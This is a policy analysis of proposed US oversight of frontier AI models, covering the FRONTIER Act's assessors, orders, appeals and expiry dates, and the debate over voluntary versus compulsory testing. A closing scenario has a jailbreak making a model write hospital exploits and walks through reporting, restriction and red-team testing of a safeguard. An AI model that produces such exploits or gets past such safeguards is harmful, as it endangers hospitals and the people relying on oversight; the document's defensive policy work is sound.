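Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official in the Commerce Department would license private assessors, called independent verification organisations. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. This would give someone outside the company a duty to report such a risk, which no current American arrangement does.

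But an assessor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer. The bill requires an annual report to Congress on the assessors' independence. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, would start with government examiners and add private ones only once the market was strong enough to resist capture by the industry. Either approach needs qualified assessors, who are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for governing frontier AI, warned that several of the necessary evaluation methods and a body of certified assessors do not yet exist.

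#### Published reasons

Officials are less likely to go beyond their evidence if they must write down why they are restricting a model, exactly what they are restricting and what would end the restriction. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to include all three in every order and send a copy to Congress. Companies could then start on the right fix immediately, and outside experts could notice if the restriction was broader than the stated danger justified.

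When officials give reasons for a decision, they can reveal sensitive information. A detailed account of a jailbreak would teach people to use it, so officials should withhold the prompts until the developer has blocked them. They have less reason to keep their procedure secret. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) quotes a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology that asked the White House only for "the parameters of the process" for reviewing models.

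#### Appeal

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could ask for a fast hearing within the government, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then take the case to the federal courts in Washington. A company that needs officials' goodwill may be more willing to use a routine hearing than to sue. The main drawback is that preparing for the hearing may take experts away from testing the model. The order's restrictions should therefore stay in force during a short appeal when the possible harm is severe.

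An appeal protects companies only if officials cannot impose the same restriction in another way. The act would make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick based his June letter on foreign military intelligence and emerging technology, so a future secretary might still use export controls by citing similar grounds.

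Other bills would create separate powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, the two departments could disagree about the same model.

#### Expiry dates

A preliminary order under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a full written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The secretary would also have to lift an order early once the developer had met its conditions or the danger had passed.

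The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a 45-day limit would not have shortened it. Expiry dates end restrictions that officials might otherwise forget or keep out of habit, but they do little about one that is too broad on the first day. Notice and a chance to fix the problem would have been more useful protections in June. The act requires both unless the danger is too urgent.

The two periods add up to 135 days, or about four and a half months. Open-weight models have recently lagged the best closed models in hacking by as little as four months, so attackers could have an equivalent before the final order ran out. The help would then be publicly available, and the secretary could no longer make the finding needed to renew an order based on it. This is sensible, because further restriction would mainly hurt defenders.

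If an order has a short time limit, a developer may wait for it to expire instead of fixing the fault. The secretary therefore needs to be able to renew the order when the evidence still supports it.

#### Protection for people who report

An earlier draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan would have banned AI companies from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would also have extended the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information through fiscal 2035. That law concerns cyber threats, so a company with a worrying biology result would need separate protection.

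If reporting a danger gave companies immunity from every claim, a careless company could file a report to escape the consequences of ignoring an earlier warning. The aviation rules suggest a better limit, which is to protect honest and prompt reports but not deliberate violations. Officials should also remain free to act on the danger itself. For example, they can require a company to block a jailbreak without fining it for reporting the problem.

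Microsoft suggests requiring companies to report defined critical incidents and using a protected channel for near misses and warning signals. Aviation already works this way, with confidential reports of small mistakes and compulsory investigations of crashes.

### Voluntary or compulsory monitoring?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that governments should know something about dangerous models. They disagree mainly over whether companies should be able to refuse a test and how much evidence officials need before they restrict a model.

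#### Preparation without broad rules

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the government prepare for dangerous AI without "blunt, ill-targeted, or burdensome regulation". The government would give CAISI more money and a clear lead role, protect whistleblowers, write contingency plans and rehearse emergencies with companies. It would also have a plan for compulsory testing ready in case voluntary cooperation failed. CNAS expected that cooperation to weaken as companies had more to lose from being open.

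The events of 2026 strongly support the paper's case for rehearsals. In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether a morning of phone calls had amounted to a demand, which is the sort of misunderstanding an exercise can reveal. The fallback plan is harder to use well because officials would have to decide when voluntary cooperation has failed, and a company that shares a little less each year may never give them an obvious moment to switch. A refusal to provide a model without its safeguards, or a set number of late submissions, would be a clearer signal.

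#### The fear of licensing

The Trump administration and other opponents of compulsory review worry that any review will turn into a licensing requirement. Officials who see every model before release could ask for delays, and companies that depend on their goodwill would find it hard to refuse. Those delays would slow American developers while Chinese ones continued. In May 2026, President Trump called off the first signing of the AI order, which at that point reportedly included a process to vet models for national security risks. He said of the American lead, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

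The limited release of GPT-5.6 shows this fear is reasonable. But it happened under a voluntary arrangement, so it is better evidence against unwritten government power than against a law limiting that power. A commentary by binarybreakaway explains that an executive order cannot compel companies to take part. Officials can still pressure them, however, with powers created for other purposes.

Voluntary promises can also carry legal consequences. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making such promises and to check that they match what the company tells Congress and regulators. Companies that follow this advice may make fewer promises, which would weaken a system that relies on them.

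Some opponents of heavy regulation would accept a federal law if it replaced state ones. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a single national framework could help consumers and industry, while differing state laws would be costly and confusing. The FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on catastrophic-risk reporting and audits. That would simplify compliance, but it would also prevent states from adding such duties when federal officials do nothing.

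#### Companies that want a law

OpenAI and Microsoft both back legal requirements for frontier models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* would concentrate on the risks with the worst consequences, avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups, and create institutions that can update their standards as evidence improves. Microsoft goes further on testing and wants compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

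Both companies may benefit from such rules, because they can afford compliance staff that a new rival cannot. Microsoft would reduce this problem by limiting compulsory government tests to models at the "true frontier", whose developers are already spending heavily. Its support is still useful evidence that a very large technology company thinks it could tolerate a compulsory test, but it does not show that the test would be quick or that governments have enough people to run it.

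#### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an anonymous congressional proposal from November, would regulate AI more like nuclear material and dangerous germs. NIST, the national laboratories, and security and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The proposal also includes independent tests of AI used in high-risk military work, and liability when contractors knowingly hide serious risks.

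Resident examiners could learn more than they would from a written report. An examiner inside OpenAI might have read the 27 June alert and asked why the hacking tests were continuing.

But examiners placed inside a company may still fail to act. The US Federal Reserve's supervisors found serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, and the Fed later concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. Examiners who spend years inside one company may also come to share its assumptions, so agencies would need to rotate them.

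The hazard levels would be harder to adapt to AI than the examiners. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and a biosafety level usually applies to a known germ. A model's measured ability depends on how much effort and computing the testers use, and it can rise when the same model gets better tools. Models would therefore need regular retesting to keep their hazard levels accurate. The proposal calls for publishing the levels within six months, which is very fast given the shortage of established tests.

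#### The fear of acting too late

Advocates of stricter limits argue that proof of danger may come only after the harm. A laboratory trial can take longer than the time between two generations of models, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model if later evidence shows it is dangerous. In September 2026 a coalition cited that summer's AI incidents and whistleblower accounts in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The coalition asked for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to set stricter rules.

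Others would put more of the burden on developers. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a licence for training any model with more than 10^25 computing operations and another for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. About 100 Nvidia H100 chips can reach that speed, so the second licence would cover many organisations that will never build a frontier model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning "superintelligence", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

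Demanding proof would often mean acting too late. Officials can instead impose a filter or a two-week restriction on suspicion alone, provided the measure ends unless stronger evidence emerges. The case for requiring a developer to show that a model is safe first is strongest for open weights, where a mistake is permanent, and weaker for a closed model whose developer can change its safeguards the same day.

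Several of these positions have support in Congress. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In November, 26 House members started a caucus to look for "targeted" AI safety measures. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, found it notable that seven of them were Republicans, because the White House has firmly opposed regulating AI.

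### One alarm from first report to resolution

Suppose a closed model has been on sale for two months. A hospital's security contractor finds a simple jailbreak that makes the model write working exploits for remote-access software that thousands of hospitals use.

On day 0 the contractor sends the exact prompts and results to a clearinghouse that cannot punish anyone. A safe-harbor rule protects her from legal action for testing in good faith. The clearinghouse removes her name and sends the report to the developer and to government testers. It also tells the software's maker about the flaws, so work on a patch can begin before anyone decides what to do about the model.

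The developer reproduces the jailbreak on day 1. Under rules agreed in advance, reproducing a reported jailbreak triggers the mildest response. The developer blocks the known prompts and searches its stored records for anyone else who used them, and customers notice almost no change.

By day 3 the testers have given the same ten tasks to the jailbroken model and to three models that are already public. The jailbroken model completes six, and the others complete none. Luck alone would rarely produce such a large gap. The result meets the trigger for the next response, because the jailbreak is easy and gives attackers capabilities they cannot get elsewhere.

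Officials then limit exploit writing to vetted users and leave the model's other capabilities on sale. They explain why in a written order that expires after 14 days, or sooner if an outside team makes 300 varied attempts to get past a new safeguard and all of them fail. A safeguard that let through 1% of attempts would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of stopping all 300. Stopping them all would therefore be good evidence that the safeguard blocks at least 99% of similar attempts, but it wouldn't show how well the safeguard blocks methods the team didn't try.

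The developer finishes the safeguard on day 9, the outside team completes its attempts on day 11, and officials lift the order on day 12. They publish their reasons immediately but withhold the prompts and software flaws until the patch is available. The hospitals still have to install the patch, so the clearinghouse keeps contacting them after the case concerning the model has closed.

| Stage | Voluntary system | Mandatory system |
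|---|---|---|
| Day 0: report | The contractor relies on the developer's promise not to sue | The law protects her |
| Day 1: records and access | The developer chooses what to share | Officials can demand test access and relevant records |
| Day 3: restriction | Officials ask the developer to limit exploit writing | Officials can order it, with written reasons |
| Days 3–11: disagreement | The developer can refuse, and officials may turn to an unrelated power | The developer can demand a hearing |
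| Day 12: end | The two sides negotiate | The order ends when the developer meets its conditions |

The voluntary system might be faster with a cooperative developer, because engineers could share unfinished results by telephone and nobody would have to prepare a legal finding. The mandatory system could make the same developer more guarded, with lawyers checking each answer. But if the developer disputes the danger and refuses to cooperate, officials in a voluntary system must accept the refusal or find another way to apply pressure, as they did in June.

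If the model had open weights, neither system could do much on day 3. A mandatory test before release might have found the problem in time, but only if the government could compel the developer to comply.

If one of the three public models had also completed six tasks, restricting the first model would achieve little, so officials should leave it on sale and ask both developers to improve their safeguards. The hospitals would need a more urgent warning, because attackers would already have a second way to get the same exploits.
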